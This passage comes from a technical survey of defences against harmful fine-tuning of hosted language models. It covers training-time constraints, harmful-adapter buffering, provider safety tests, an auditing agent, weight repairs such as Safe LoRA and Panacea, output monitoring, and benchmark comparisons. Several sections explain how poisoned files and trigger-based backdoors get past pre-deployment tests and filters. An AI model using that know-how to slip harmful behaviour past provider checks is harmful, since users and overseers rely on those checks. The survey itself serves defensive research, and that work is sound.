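A refusal that breaks the threshold contributes at least 1 to the sum, and no refusal contributes less than 0. The average of the ramp is therefore never smaller than the true share, so keeping g at or below zero is enough to satisfy the original rule.

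The main experiments use a slope β of 10. With τ = 0.1, the ramp then simplifies to 10 × max(0, Δᵢ), and the rule requires the average of max(0, Δᵢ) to be at most 0.005. At these settings the method still controls an average, but gains on some refusals cannot offset losses on others. The rule is also strict, since the ten bad refusals in the example bring this average to 0.08, 16 times the limit. With this ramp, every refusal that has worsened at all gets the same weight, although the paper describes the correction as emphasising examples near or above the threshold.

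The provider also needs a way to stay within the limit during training. Let s be the change in the weights that the customer's batch calls for. To a first approximation, it changes g by ∇g·s. Entesari and Fazlyab look for the step s′ that is closest to s and keeps the predicted value of g at or below zero:

minimise ‖s′ − s‖² subject to g + ∇g·s′ ≤ 0

(They state the rule with a general constant, and their choice of that constant reduces it to this form.) If s already satisfies the condition, the provider uses it unchanged. Otherwise the closest permitted step lies straight back along the gradient of g, so s′ = s − μ∇g for some positive μ. Putting this into the condition and solving for equality gives

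μ = (g + ∇g·s) / ‖∇g‖²

Suppose a model has two weights and the customer's batch would change them by (0.02, 0.01). Only the second weight affects safety, so ∇g = (0, 1). If g is −0.05, its predicted value after the step is −0.04, which is within the limit of 0, and the step stays the same. If g is −0.003, the predicted value is 0.007, which exceeds the limit. Then μ is 0.007 and the corrected step is (0.02, 0.003). The correction keeps the full change to the first weight and reduces the change to the second only enough to meet the limit.

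The guarantee is approximate in practice. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales gradients. The provider also estimates g from ten refusals at a time, too few to measure a rate of 5% accurately.

The method needs a set of refusals, 5,000 in the experiments, but no harmful answers. It also needs a second pass at each step, which raised the time per step from 137 to 282 milliseconds. A variant that avoids the separate pass takes less compute and was about as accurate on the customer's tasks, but it allowed more harmful output on maths problems and news topics.

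The table gives the main results for Qwen-3.5-4B with this defence. The aligned model scored 35.0 for harm before fine-tuning.

| Poison ratio | Film reviews: harmful score | Film reviews: accuracy | Maths: harmful score | Maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.1 | 96.2% | 38.6 | 39.5% |
| 10% | 32.5 | 95.7% | 38.9 | 38.2% |
| 25% | 33.9 | 96.0% | 40.4 | 38.0% |
| 50% | 34.0 | 95.7% | 36.0 | 26.7% |

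Harm stayed close to its starting level even when half the file was poisoned, and accuracy on film reviews fell by only one or two points. Accuracy on maths fell much more. The model solved between 63% and 67% of the problems without a defence, and 27 points fewer with the defence when only 5% of the file was poisoned. The method may be treating some changes that maths requires as threats to the refusals. That would fit the finding by Ham and colleagues that maths problems also push a model's weights against its safety training.

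### Antibody

Nguyen and colleagues published Antibody in March 2026. It hardens the model and then also changes the customer's run.

Like Booster, Antibody hardens the model by penalising the gap between the current harmful loss and the lowest harmful loss within a small distance of the current weights, which it estimates with one simulated step. Booster gives this penalty a fixed coefficient λ, while Antibody recalculates the coefficient at every training step and sets it to zero whenever training on refusals already shrinks the gap fast enough.

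It also adds a loss that trains the model to produce a generic refusal after the simulated step, in which the provider moves the weights a short way in the harmful direction. PATCHER does much the same with a longer attack.

In the customer's run, Antibody uses the model itself to decide how much each example should count. For a prompt xᵢ with the customer's answer yᵢ and a generic refusal y_r, it calculates

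rᵢ = log [ P(yᵢ | xᵢ) / P(y_r | xᵢ) ]

An aligned model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so r should be low for poisoned examples. For ordinary examples, r should be high and should rise as the model learns the task. Antibody then gives each example in the batch a weight proportional to e^r. (The temperature, which controls how sharply the weights differ, is 1 here.) Suppose a batch contains nine ordinary examples with r = 2 and one poisoned example with r = −3. The poisoned example would get a tenth of the total weight in standard training, but gets less than a thousandth with Antibody.

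This works only while the model can still distinguish poisoned examples from benign ones. If poisoned examples weaken the refusals, their r rises, which gives them more weight in training and weakens the refusals further. The extra loss in the alignment stage is meant to prevent this.

The weights could also put the appliance firm's longer answers at a disadvantage. A long answer, however good, is less probable than a short one because its probability is a product over more tokens. Nguyen and colleagues assume in their analysis that answers are similar in length, but the firm's answers vary. Unless the provider corrects for length, a careful explanation of an error code might count for much less than "Yes, it does."

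Antibody needs refusals and harmful answers for alignment, but no safety data during the customer's job. Each alignment step takes about four gradient calculations instead of one, and each step of the customer's job evaluates a generic refusal for every prompt in addition to the customer's answer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 maths examples. As p rose from zero to 25%, the harmful score without a defence increased from 2.1 to 27.9, while Antibody's never exceeded 1.3. Average accuracy was 15.1% with Antibody and 11.3% without a defence. They also added Antibody's parts one at a time at p = 20%, with the following results.

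| Training | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.9 | 10.9% |
| With the hardening penalty | 13.0 | 16.0% |
| With weighted examples as well | 4.4 | 13.8% |
| With the extra refusal loss (full Antibody) | 1.2 | 15.1% |

General instructions were again harder to defend against. On AlpacaEval, Antibody's harm score was 24.2, lower than the 39.5 without a defence but higher than Lisa's 11.4, though Nguyen and colleagues ran that test only once. Antibody also weakened at high learning rates, and harm rose sharply at 10⁻⁴, ten times their usual rate.

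A provider can combine the two approaches. Entesari and Fazlyab applied their chance constraint to models that had been through Antibody's alignment stage. When half of the maths file was poisoned, Qwen-3.5-9B's harm score was 34.1 with this combination and 54.8 with the constraint after ordinary alignment. Accuracy was about the same. On film reviews and news topics, however, the models were less harmful with Antibody alone than with the combination.

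### Training with a harmful adapter attached

The other methods try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. At the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Ham and colleagues instead proposed making the model harmful before the customer's run and undoing the change afterwards.

The idea relies on gradients shrinking as a model learns to predict an answer. A model that already complies with harmful requests has little left to learn from poisoned samples, but it can still learn to answer questions about error codes.

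The provider first trains a LoRA adapter, called BufferLoRA, on harmful questions with harmful answers. During the customer's job, it attaches this adapter, freezes it, and trains a separate adapter on the customer's file. The weights during the job are W + H + BA, where W is the original model, H is BufferLoRA and BA is the customer's adapter. Afterwards the provider removes BufferLoRA and keeps W + BA. If H already makes the model give harmful answers, training on more of them should change BA little.

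An earlier method, Security Vectors, used the same technique in 2024. Ham and colleagues explain why it works by citing their finding that further training barely pushes an already harmful model against its safety training. They also found that the model's gradients on maths problems stayed about as large as before and pointed in much the same direction.

The provider also trains a second adapter, ReinforceLoRA, to restore refusals while the first, harmful adapter is attached. After the customer's job, the provider removes the parts of ReinforceLoRA that overlap most with the customer's adapter, then averages what remains with the customer's adapter. Training ReinforceLoRA on refusals alone made the model refuse everything, so its training data also includes ordinary questions with helpful answers.

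The provider needs 5,000 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and 5,000 harmless questions with helpful answers. It trains both adapters once and reuses them for every customer, so each job takes little more compute than usual. Ham and colleagues report better safety and task performance than earlier defences, without using any safety data during the customer's run.

The protection should be strongest when the poison resembles what BufferLoRA has already learned. Ham and colleagues assume that the customer's harmful prompts differ from the provider's, but an unfamiliar kind of harm, such as code with subtle security flaws, could still produce a large gradient. The customer's adapter also learns alongside BufferLoRA but has to work without it, and the method doesn't guarantee that it will behave the same way. The provider would also have to keep BufferLoRA secure, because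 anyone who had both it and the model's weights could turn off the refusals without any training.

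## Testing, repairing and monitoring the fine-tuned model

After training, the provider can test the model directly instead of predicting its behaviour from the customer's data. It can then block the model, try to repair it, or release it and monitor how people use it.

### Tests before deployment

Microsoft tests each fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 model before the customer can deploy it. An automated system simulates a conversation with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm that Microsoft checks for in the training file. If harmful content appears more often than Microsoft accepts, the customer cannot deploy the model. Microsoft then names the categories that failed, suggests reviewing the training data, and does not charge for the training. It keeps no record of the test except the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable".

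In its general documentation on safety evaluation, Microsoft defines a "defect rate" as the percentage of test cases that exceed a set level of severity. Language models score the test cases, using Microsoft's definition of each risk. If six of 200 answers to questions about violence exceed the set level, the defect rate is 3%. With a limit of 5%, the model would pass, although it would still give a harmful answer to about one such question in 33.

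OpenAI tests the fine-tuned model for 13 categories of harm, including instructions for illegal acts, propaganda, sensitive data, and advice that breaks its policies. Each category has its own threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. The customer can see which categories failed and add training data to correct them. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test questions.

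An honest customer's model is more likely to fail a test that has more categories. If a safe model had a 2% chance of failing each category through bad luck, and the categories were independent, it would fail at least one of 13 about 23% of the time, compared with 8% for four categories. A provider can reduce these failures by asking more questions in each category, which makes the measured rates less noisy.

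The appliance firm's model might pass either test and still tell shoppers how to bypass a flame sensor. Microsoft's four categories don't clearly cover such instructions. OpenAI's "advice" category might, but the test could detect the problem only if it included a question about gas appliances, which is unlikely in a test written for every customer. The firm would have to write those questions itself. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations, but it has scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026 and directs users to another tool, Promptfoo.

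### What OpenAI's tests blocked

In 2024, Bowen and colleagues built files of 5,000 examples that show how OpenAI's test worked in practice. They made one clean version and four poisoned versions of each kind of file, with between 0.5% and 2% of the examples poisoned. The clean files for the harmful questions and for the slanted answers contained only book passages.

| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
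|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers, clean file | Blocked | Passed |
| Harmful questions and answers, four poisoned files | All blocked | All blocked |
| Slanted answers about Joe Biden, clean file | Blocked | Blocked |
| Slanted answers about Joe Biden, four poisoned files | All blocked | All passed |
| Code with a backdoor, clean file | Passed | Passed |
| Code with a backdoor, four poisoned files | All passed | All passed |

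OpenAI stopped one of these jobs, which fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on data with 2% slanted answers, when it screened the training file. It blocked all the others after training, when it tested the finished models. OpenAI ran no such test on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. When Bowen and colleagues trained them on the harmful questions and answers, both learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour and remained available for use.

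Bowen and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI blocked every version of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini poisoned with harmful answers. For GPT-4o mini, this is weak evidence that OpenAI detected the harmful answers, because it also blocked the version trained only on book passages. Those passages alone may have been enough to get the poisoned versions blocked.

The evidence for GPT-4o is better. OpenAI blocked one of the two versions trained only on book passages, but it passed all four versions trained on files that combined at least 98% book passages with a few politically slanted answers. Book passages therefore did not usually make GPT-4o fail, so the harmful answers are the most likely reason that all four versions trained with them failed. The smallest of the files with harmful answers held 25 such examples. The test missed the political slant, even though GPT-4o reached nearly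 the highest possible score for political bias.

The blocks on models fine-tuned on clean files may not be false alarms, since benign fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. But one pure-book file passed and another failed with the same base model, which suggests that GPT-4o was close to a threshold and that chance determined the result.

An honest customer's model can also fail the safety test because the test has changed. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that GPT-4.1 mini failed OpenAI's safety test after being trained to turn questions about data analysis into a plan. The customer then repeated an earlier job whose model had passed, using the same data, settings and random seed, and the new model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and advised waiting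 a day or two before retrying.

The reply suggests that the fault lay in OpenAI's system and not in the data. This is a single report, but it illustrates a problem that the 2024 results do not show. A customer cannot fix such a fault by editing the file, and the failure message does not indicate this. A provider could catch such faults early by regularly running the test on its own aligned model. Since that model has not changed, a sudden worsening of its score would mean that the test is faulty.

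### Why a backdoor can pass

For a model with a backdoor, let a be the rate of harmful answers without the trigger, b the rate with it, and ε the share of test prompts that happen to contain it. The test then measures

(1 − ε)a + εb

The Llama model that learned a backdoor from 100 poisoned samples complied with 96% of triggered requests. If such a model gives harmful answers to 1% of ordinary prompts, a test without the trigger would measure only that 1%. Even if one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger by accident, the rate would rise only to 1.1%. Without the trigger, testing 10,000 prompts instead of 100 would measure the 1% more precisely but would not reveal the backdoor.

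The code backdoor tested by Bowen and colleagues, which was triggered by the year 2025, shows a second problem. Most of the GPT models did not learn it, so the test was not wrong to pass them. But GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at p = 2% and still passed. To catch it, OpenAI would have needed prompts that mentioned 2025 and a judge that looked for security flaws, which are not among OpenAI's 13 categories.

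A customer's model can only learn a trigger that appears in some form in its training file, which the provider has. A test that draws its questions from that file therefore has a much better chance of finding a trigger than one that uses a fixed list of questions.

### An agent that audits each job

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of tools and told it to investigate a fine-tuning job and rate the job's risk from 0 to 10. They chose Sonnet over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material.

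The agent can read individual training examples or request a summary of the whole file, which other models prepare in chunks so that every line is read. It can ask the model the same question before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. It can also run Python code and test the model on a standard set of 330 harmful prompts, either as written or adapted to something it found in the file. In one audit, it noticed a short marker in some training examples, added it to harmful questions, and confirmed that the fine-tuned model stopped refusing them. A typical audit takes about 20 turns.

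Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight were harmful, including models trained on "obedient agent" examples, on encoded text, on insecure code with and without a trigger, and on a file with only 1% harmful data. All eight had got past the existing checks. The other five were trained on benign data: two sets of general instructions (Alpaca and HelpSteer), questions about proteins, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

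The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that the agent flagged at risk thresholds that allow a given rate of false alarms.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful prompts only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
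| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus adapted harmful prompts | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus file summary and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result is the 56.2% in the last row. At that setting, the agent detected each of the eight harmful models in at least one audit. The adapted prompts made the largest difference, as expected if harmful models often look safe until someone asks the right kind of question.

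The false-alarm rate is less certain than it appears in the table. With 100 benign audits, a single audit separates a rate of zero from 1%. With every tool available, allowing that one false alarm raised detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same audits they reported, and the 100 benign audits covered only five models. A provider would need to reset the threshold using its own customers' jobs. Its false-alarm rate could be lower, because the study deliberately included difficult benign cases.

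Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are harmful, and the agent performs as reported. It flags 56 of the harmful jobs and 99 of the harmless ones, so nearly two thirds of the flagged customers are innocent. If only ten of the jobs were harmful, about 95% of those flagged would be innocent. The provider could use the flags to decide which jobs a person should review, but it could not reject customers because of a flag alone.

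The agent did worst on a model trained on lists of numbers that a misaligned model had written. Nothing in the training file revealed the problem, and the agent occasionally succeeded mostly because it suspected the wrong kind of attack. It also struggled with one of the two encoded datasets, and it tended to miss the file with 1% harmful data unless it could request a summary of the whole file.

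Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. The Alpaca model had lost some of its safeguards, which often happens after benign fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues counted these models as benign because their training data contained no attack, but a provider might reasonably want to know about them. A capable auditor can also get a harmful answer from an unmodified model, so one such answer does not prove that fine-tuning damaged the model.

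Repeating the audit catches more harmful cases but costs more than ten times as much per job. When a second agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving a verdict, it caught 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false alarms. A single agent with the same tools, which let it read training examples and question both models, caught 5.6%. The agent dates from 2025, and a newer model would probably spot patterns in a file better, but Egler and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as well.

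### Safe LoRA

A provider that finds a model unsafe can try to repair it instead of rejecting the job. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a repair that needs no training or data. The method keeps the parts of the customer's update that resemble the changes made by alignment and shrinks the rest.

For each layer the provider computes an alignment matrix,

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

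where the two sets of weights come from the same model before and after alignment. For an open-weight model these can be the published base and chat versions. The provider then calculates

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If ΔW is the change that LoRA learned for that layer, the product BA, the repaired change is CΔW.

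Repairing every layer would remove much of what the customer paid for, so the provider first compares ΔW with CΔW for each layer. It treats the two as vectors and measures the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. It replaces ΔW with CΔW only in layers where the cosine falls below a threshold τ.

Suppose a tiny layer has a V with 0.96 and 0.28 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so alignment mostly changed the first direction. Then ‖V‖ is 1 and C has 0.92 and 0.08 on its diagonal. If the customer's training produced the change (0.1, 0.3), the repaired change is about (0.09, 0.02), which keeps most of the first part and removes almost all of the second. The cosine between the original and repaired changes is 0.54, so a provider with τ = 0.6 would make the repair and one with τ = 0.35 would not.

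Hsu and colleagues present C as a faster version of the standard projection formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and report that it often works better. The two are quite different. If V is square and invertible, the standard formula simplifies to the identity matrix, which changes nothing. C has an effect because it scales each direction by how strongly alignment changed it.

Two chat models were fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries, with and without 100 added harmful examples. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and summary quality is measured by word overlap with a reference summary. Each cell gives the result before and after the repair.

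| Model and file | Harmfulness | Not refused | Summary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, poisoned | 2.63 → 1.30 | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, clean | 1.27 → 1.06 | 9.7% → 3.9% | 49.6% → 51.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, poisoned | 1.65 → 1.27 | 20.6% → 10.3% | 49.4% → 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, clean | 1.16 → 1.15 | 7.3% → 7.0% | 49.0% → 47.6% |

The repair reduced quality very little in these tests. It changed about 11% of the adapted layers in Llama-2 and 35% in Llama-3. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, which contains no deliberate poison, it cut the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse from 86.7% to 6.7%.

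The paper's most dramatic result is less informative. After training on 100 harmful examples and nothing else, Llama-2 failed to refuse 95.8% of requests, and the repair reduced this to 3.0%. But here the researchers repaired every layer, and the repaired model's harmfulness, refusals and general ability almost exactly matched the original's. The repair seems to have simply undone the fine-tuning, which a provider could do by deleting the customer's adapter.

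The method also assumes that V represents safety, which is doubtful. V is the difference between a base model and a chat model, so it includes everything the developer taught the chat model about following instructions. The cosine also stays the same if ΔW changes sign, so the comparison cannot distinguish an update that strengthens alignment from one that reverses it. In later tests by the developers of another repair method, Safe LoRA barely changed the harmful score.

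The choice of the unaligned model may matter less. *SafeMERGE* (2025) applied Safe LoRA to newer Llama and Qwen models and built V for Qwen-2 once with the base model and once with a copy given extra safety training. Most of the repaired layers were the same, although the best value of τ appeared to depend on which model was used. *SafeMERGE* tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, so a provider would have to test several repaired copies of each model before picking one.

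### Panacea

The other repair grew out of an experiment in *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which added random noise to the weights of a model fine-tuned on maths problems with p = 0.1. Surprisingly, the harmful score fell, and more noise lowered it further. Accuracy also fell, and at the highest noise level the model solved only 0.7% of the problems.

They read this as a sign that random changes can restore safety. At high noise levels, a simpler explanation is that the model is too badly damaged to write any coherent answer, harmful or not. The finding is more useful as a reason to look for a change that disrupts harmful answers without affecting performance on the customer's task.

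Panacea searches for that change while the customer's job is running. Let g be the loss on the customer's file and h the loss on a set of harmful answers that the provider holds. The method looks for weights w and an added change ε that maximise

λ [ h(w + ε) − h(w) ] − g(w), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The bracket measures how much ε raises the harmful loss, ρ limits the size of ε, and λ sets how much this goal counts against learning the task. Treating h as a straight line near w gives the best ε directly:

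ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

If ∇h is (3, −4) and ρ is 1, then ε is (0.6, −0.8) and the harmful loss rises by about 5. The same ε changes the task loss by about ε·∇g, which is small if ∇g is nearly perpendicular to ∇h.

Each training step needs three gradients. The provider calculates ∇g on a batch from the customer's file and ∇h on a batch of harmful answers, works out ε, and calculates ∇h again at w + ε. It then updates the weights:

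w ← w + η [ λ (∇h(w + ε) − ∇h(w)) − ∇g(w) ]

When training ends, the provider adds the last ε to the weights and deploys the result. The provider must therefore plan a Panacea repair before the job starts, and must have harmful examples to use in it (the experiments used 1,000). Panacea does not require control of the alignment stage, so a company that hosts other developers' models could use it.

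The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B with maths problems as the task.

| Poison ratio | Harmful score: ordinary training | Harmful score: Panacea | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 16.4% | 15.0% |
| 5% | 27.5 | 9.9 | 16.0% | 16.3% |
| 10% | 45.8 | 20.1 | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| 15% | 56.2 | 29.1 | 15.4% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 67.0 | 34.8 | 15.2% | 16.2% |

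Panacea lowered the harmful score by 21.2 points on average and hardly affected accuracy. At p = 20%, however, the repaired model still gave harmful answers to a third of the test prompts, and no provider should deploy such a model. At p = 10%, the gain depended heavily on the task. The score fell from 55.5 to 32.2 with film reviews, but only from 54.3 to 44.5 with news topics and from 23.1 to 18.7 with general instructions, which are closest to the appliance firm's chats. Gemma2-9B improved most, from 37.8 to 10.7 on maths.

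The harmful examples in these tests came from the same public dataset as the provider's own, although the two sets did not overlap. Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test with customer harmful data from a different source. The repair lowered the harmful score from 74.6 to 11.7 at p = 5% and from 84.8 to 41.7 at p = 10%, so it carries over to unfamiliar harmful data, but less completely as the share of poisoned data grows.

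Almost all of Panacea's benefit comes from adding ε at the end. On the maths task, a model trained with Panacea had a harm score of 44.3 before the researchers added ε and 20.1 afterwards, compared with 45.8 for ordinary training. Reducing λ to a tenth of its usual value made little difference, raising the score only to 22.5. A provider might therefore get much of the improvement by running an ordinary job and calculating ε once at the end, which would avoid two of the three gradient calculations at each step. A larger λ reduced the harm score further, to 5.3, but cut accuracy from 16.7% to 8.7%.

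Both repairs change the weights after the customer's training, so the provider has to test the repaired model's refusals and task performance again. Neither repair targets a backdoor. Panacea's ε comes from harmful answers without the trigger, and it may or may not weaken the behaviour that the trigger brings out.

### Monitoring the model in use

Once customers start using a hosted model, the provider can check both the prompts and the answers. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models on its service with content filters, which it now calls guardrails, and with separate models that detect abuse.

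Monitoring can catch some of what a test before deployment misses. A tester has to guess the trigger of a backdoor, but whoever uses the backdoor must send the trigger to the provider's server. A filter on the model's answers can block instructions for making a weapon even if it doesn't recognise the trigger in the prompt. The filter would probably not stop insecure code or bad advice about gas hobs, because those answers look ordinary.

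The provider also gets many chances to notice a malicious customer. Huang and colleagues found that a filter missed 7.71% of harmful training examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. If a filter had the same error rates on the model's answers and its errors were independent, it would miss three harmful answers in a row about 0.05% of the time. But a filter that is weak on one topic may miss all three.

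False alarms are a bigger problem when filtering replies than when screening a file. If the appliance firm's assistant sent 10,000 replies a day, the same filter would wrongly flag about 360 of them, and a shopper asking about a gas leak might get no answer. A provider could immediately block only the most severe answers and use milder flags to look for accounts with unusually many. It could then easily distinguish the firm's 360 flags about burns and blades from those of an account that keeps asking for phishing emails.

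All of this depends on the provider hosting the model. If customers can download the weights, they can run the model on their own machines, where the provider can't see prompts or answers, or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. If the model was fine-tuned with LoRA on an open-weight base model, customers only need to download the small adapter file.

Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, the provider's remaining control is contractual. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, updated in July 2026, binds anyone who downloads the company's model weights and extends to modified versions. People who use the models through its hosted platform, Tinker, must also accept its terms of service. A company can enforce such a policy only if it learns of a violation, and it has to rely on others to tell it about violations involving downloaded models. A provider that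 hands over weights should therefore apply a stricter test before release, because that test is its last chance to stop a harmful model.

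## How the defences perform when tested side by side

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the model, task and settings for testing it. A provider deciding between Lisa and Safe LoRA needs results for both on the same model and poisoned files.

### The September 2026 comparison

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab compared their chance constraint with seven earlier defences: Vaccine, Booster, Lisa, Safe LoRA, and three that change the customer's training run. Of these three, SaLoRA calculates a safety direction in advance and removes it from every gradient. SafeGrad removes the part of the customer's gradient that conflicts with the gradient of a safety loss. AsFT penalises weight changes that are at right angles to the direction in which alignment moved the weights.

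Every file had N = 1,000 examples, and every defence ran with three random seeds. The poison ratio p ranged from 5% to 50% on Qwen-3.5-4B and was fixed at 50% on Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives harmful scores for Qwen-3.5-4B with film reviews, and accuracy at p = 50%. Before the customer's training, the aligned model had a harmful score of 35.0 and an accuracy of 94.0%.

| Defence | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | Accuracy at 50% |
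|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 43.7 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 97.3% |
| Vaccine | 57.5 | 60.4 | 66.5 | 68.8 | 96.3% |
| Booster | 46.4 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 66.5 | 94.3% |
| SaLoRA | 43.0 | 46.7 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 97.5% |
| Lisa | 39.5 | 42.1 | 44.7 | 48.9 | 96.8% |
| SafeGrad | 37.7 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 96.7% |
| AsFT | 37.8 | 37.4 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 95.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.1 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 95.2% |
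| Chance constraint | 31.1 | 32.5 | 33.9 | 34.0 | 95.7% |

Vaccine and Booster did worse than no defence at every poison ratio, and the same happened on news topics and maths problems. This may be due to the length of alignment rather than the methods themselves. Entesari and Fazlyab ran ordinary alignment for three epochs but ran Vaccine and Booster for 20, following the original papers. Running ordinary alignment for 20 epochs would have separated the two effects.

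On the other two models, Vaccine and Booster each produced a lower harmful score than no defence in five of the six combinations of model and task, though some reductions were only about a point. The best result was Booster's on Qwen-3.5-9B with maths problems, where the harmful score fell from 68.1 to 61.9 and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 59.7%.

The results for Safe LoRA and AsFT barely changed as p rose. The maths results for Qwen-3.5-4B, where the aligned model solved 17.0% of the problems, suggest why.

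| Defence | Harmful score, p = 5% | Accuracy, p = 5% | Harmful score, p = 50% | Accuracy, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 66.5% | 63.7 | 63.3% |
| SaLoRA | 46.9 | 68.3% | 65.6 | 65.5% |
| SafeGrad | 41.5 | 62.3% | 49.5 | 54.2% |
| Lisa | 42.0 | 37.7% | 53.2 | 29.0% |
| Chance constraint | 38.6 | 39.5% | 36.0 | 26.7% |
| AsFT | 36.7 | 15.3% | 34.8 | 13.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.4 | 14.7% | 35.8 | 13.5% |

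Models protected by Safe LoRA or AsFT ended up about as harmful as the aligned model and slightly worse at maths. Both methods seem to have cancelled most of what the model learned from the customer's file, both useful and harmful. This failure doesn't show up in the film-review test because the aligned model could already classify the reviews.

Entesari and Fazlyab argue that defences should be compared by how much the model learns while harm stays at the aligned model's level, and by that standard their method does best. A provider with a good filter might prefer SafeGrad, because at p = 5% it prevented nearly half of the added harm and lost only about four points of accuracy, while the chance constraint prevented 70% and lost 27 points.

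The comparison also has a conflict of interest, because the people who ran it developed one of the methods. They tuned that method's settings on Qwen-3.5-4B with film reviews, one of the test cases, but took the other methods' settings from the original papers. The tuning probably helped little, because the harmful score stayed between 30.0 and 35.0 for every setting they tried. Using settings chosen for older models may have hurt the other methods more than the tuning helped this one.

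Antibody, the strongest competitor, appears only in the appendix. At p = 50%, it had a lower harmful score than the chance constraint in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and it solved more maths problems on all three models. But its accuracy on film reviews was nine or ten points lower with the two Qwen models.

Entesari and Fazlyab report Antibody separately because its alignment stage changes both the training objective and the number of epochs. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies equally to Vaccine and Booster, which are in the main results. Antibody had much of its advantage before the model was trained on any customer data. After its alignment stage, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful score of 42.6, compared with 78.6 after ordinary alignment.

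### What the benchmark can measure

The alignment stage in this benchmark is a poor stand-in for a commercial provider's, because it made Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B more harmful than the versions their developers released. On film reviews, the chance constraint then kept Llama's harmfulness at 77.6, close to its level after that stage. This is a success by the benchmark's standard, but the protected model was still 22 points more harmful than the one Meta released. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method would preserve Meta's own safety training.

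Two of the three tasks are also poor tests of whether a defence lets the model learn. On news topics, Qwen-3.5-4B scored 100% before the alignment stage, 89.0% after it, and 89.0% after undefended fine-tuning on the half-poisoned file. Fine-tuning on the customer's data produced no measurable learning, so a defence that blocked all learning would have looked harmless.

The scoring rule may partly explain the perfect starting score. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right label, so an untrained chat model could pass by mentioning several topics. Of the three tasks, only maths shows clearly when a defence prevents learning.

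The test sets are small too. If a model's true harmful score is s and the test has n prompts, chance alone gives the measured score a standard error of

√(s(1 − s)/n)

The standard error from the choice of prompts is about 1.8 points for a score of 0.35 on 700 prompts, and about 1.5 points for 95% accuracy on 200 examples. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice as wide. On film reviews at p = 50%, Safe LoRA scored 36.3 and the chance constraint 34.0, a difference too small to rank them. Vaccine scored 14 points higher than no defence, a difference far too large for the choice of prompts to explain. Running three seeds does not remove this error, because each run uses the same 700 prompts. The error matters less when two methods are compared on the same prompts.

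### Random seeds and test settings

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety results change when nothing important about the training changes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on harmless instructions from Dolly and Alpaca, repeating each run with five seeds and saving the model after each of five epochs. Together with some further runs, this gave 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, which they tested on 440 unsafe requests.

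In the most extreme case, changing the seed raised the share of requests that Llama fulfilled after four epochs on Dolly from 73% to 82%. The improvements reported for many defences are no larger than this difference. Results also varied between repeated tests of a single model when its output was sampled with some randomness, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning. More randomness made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

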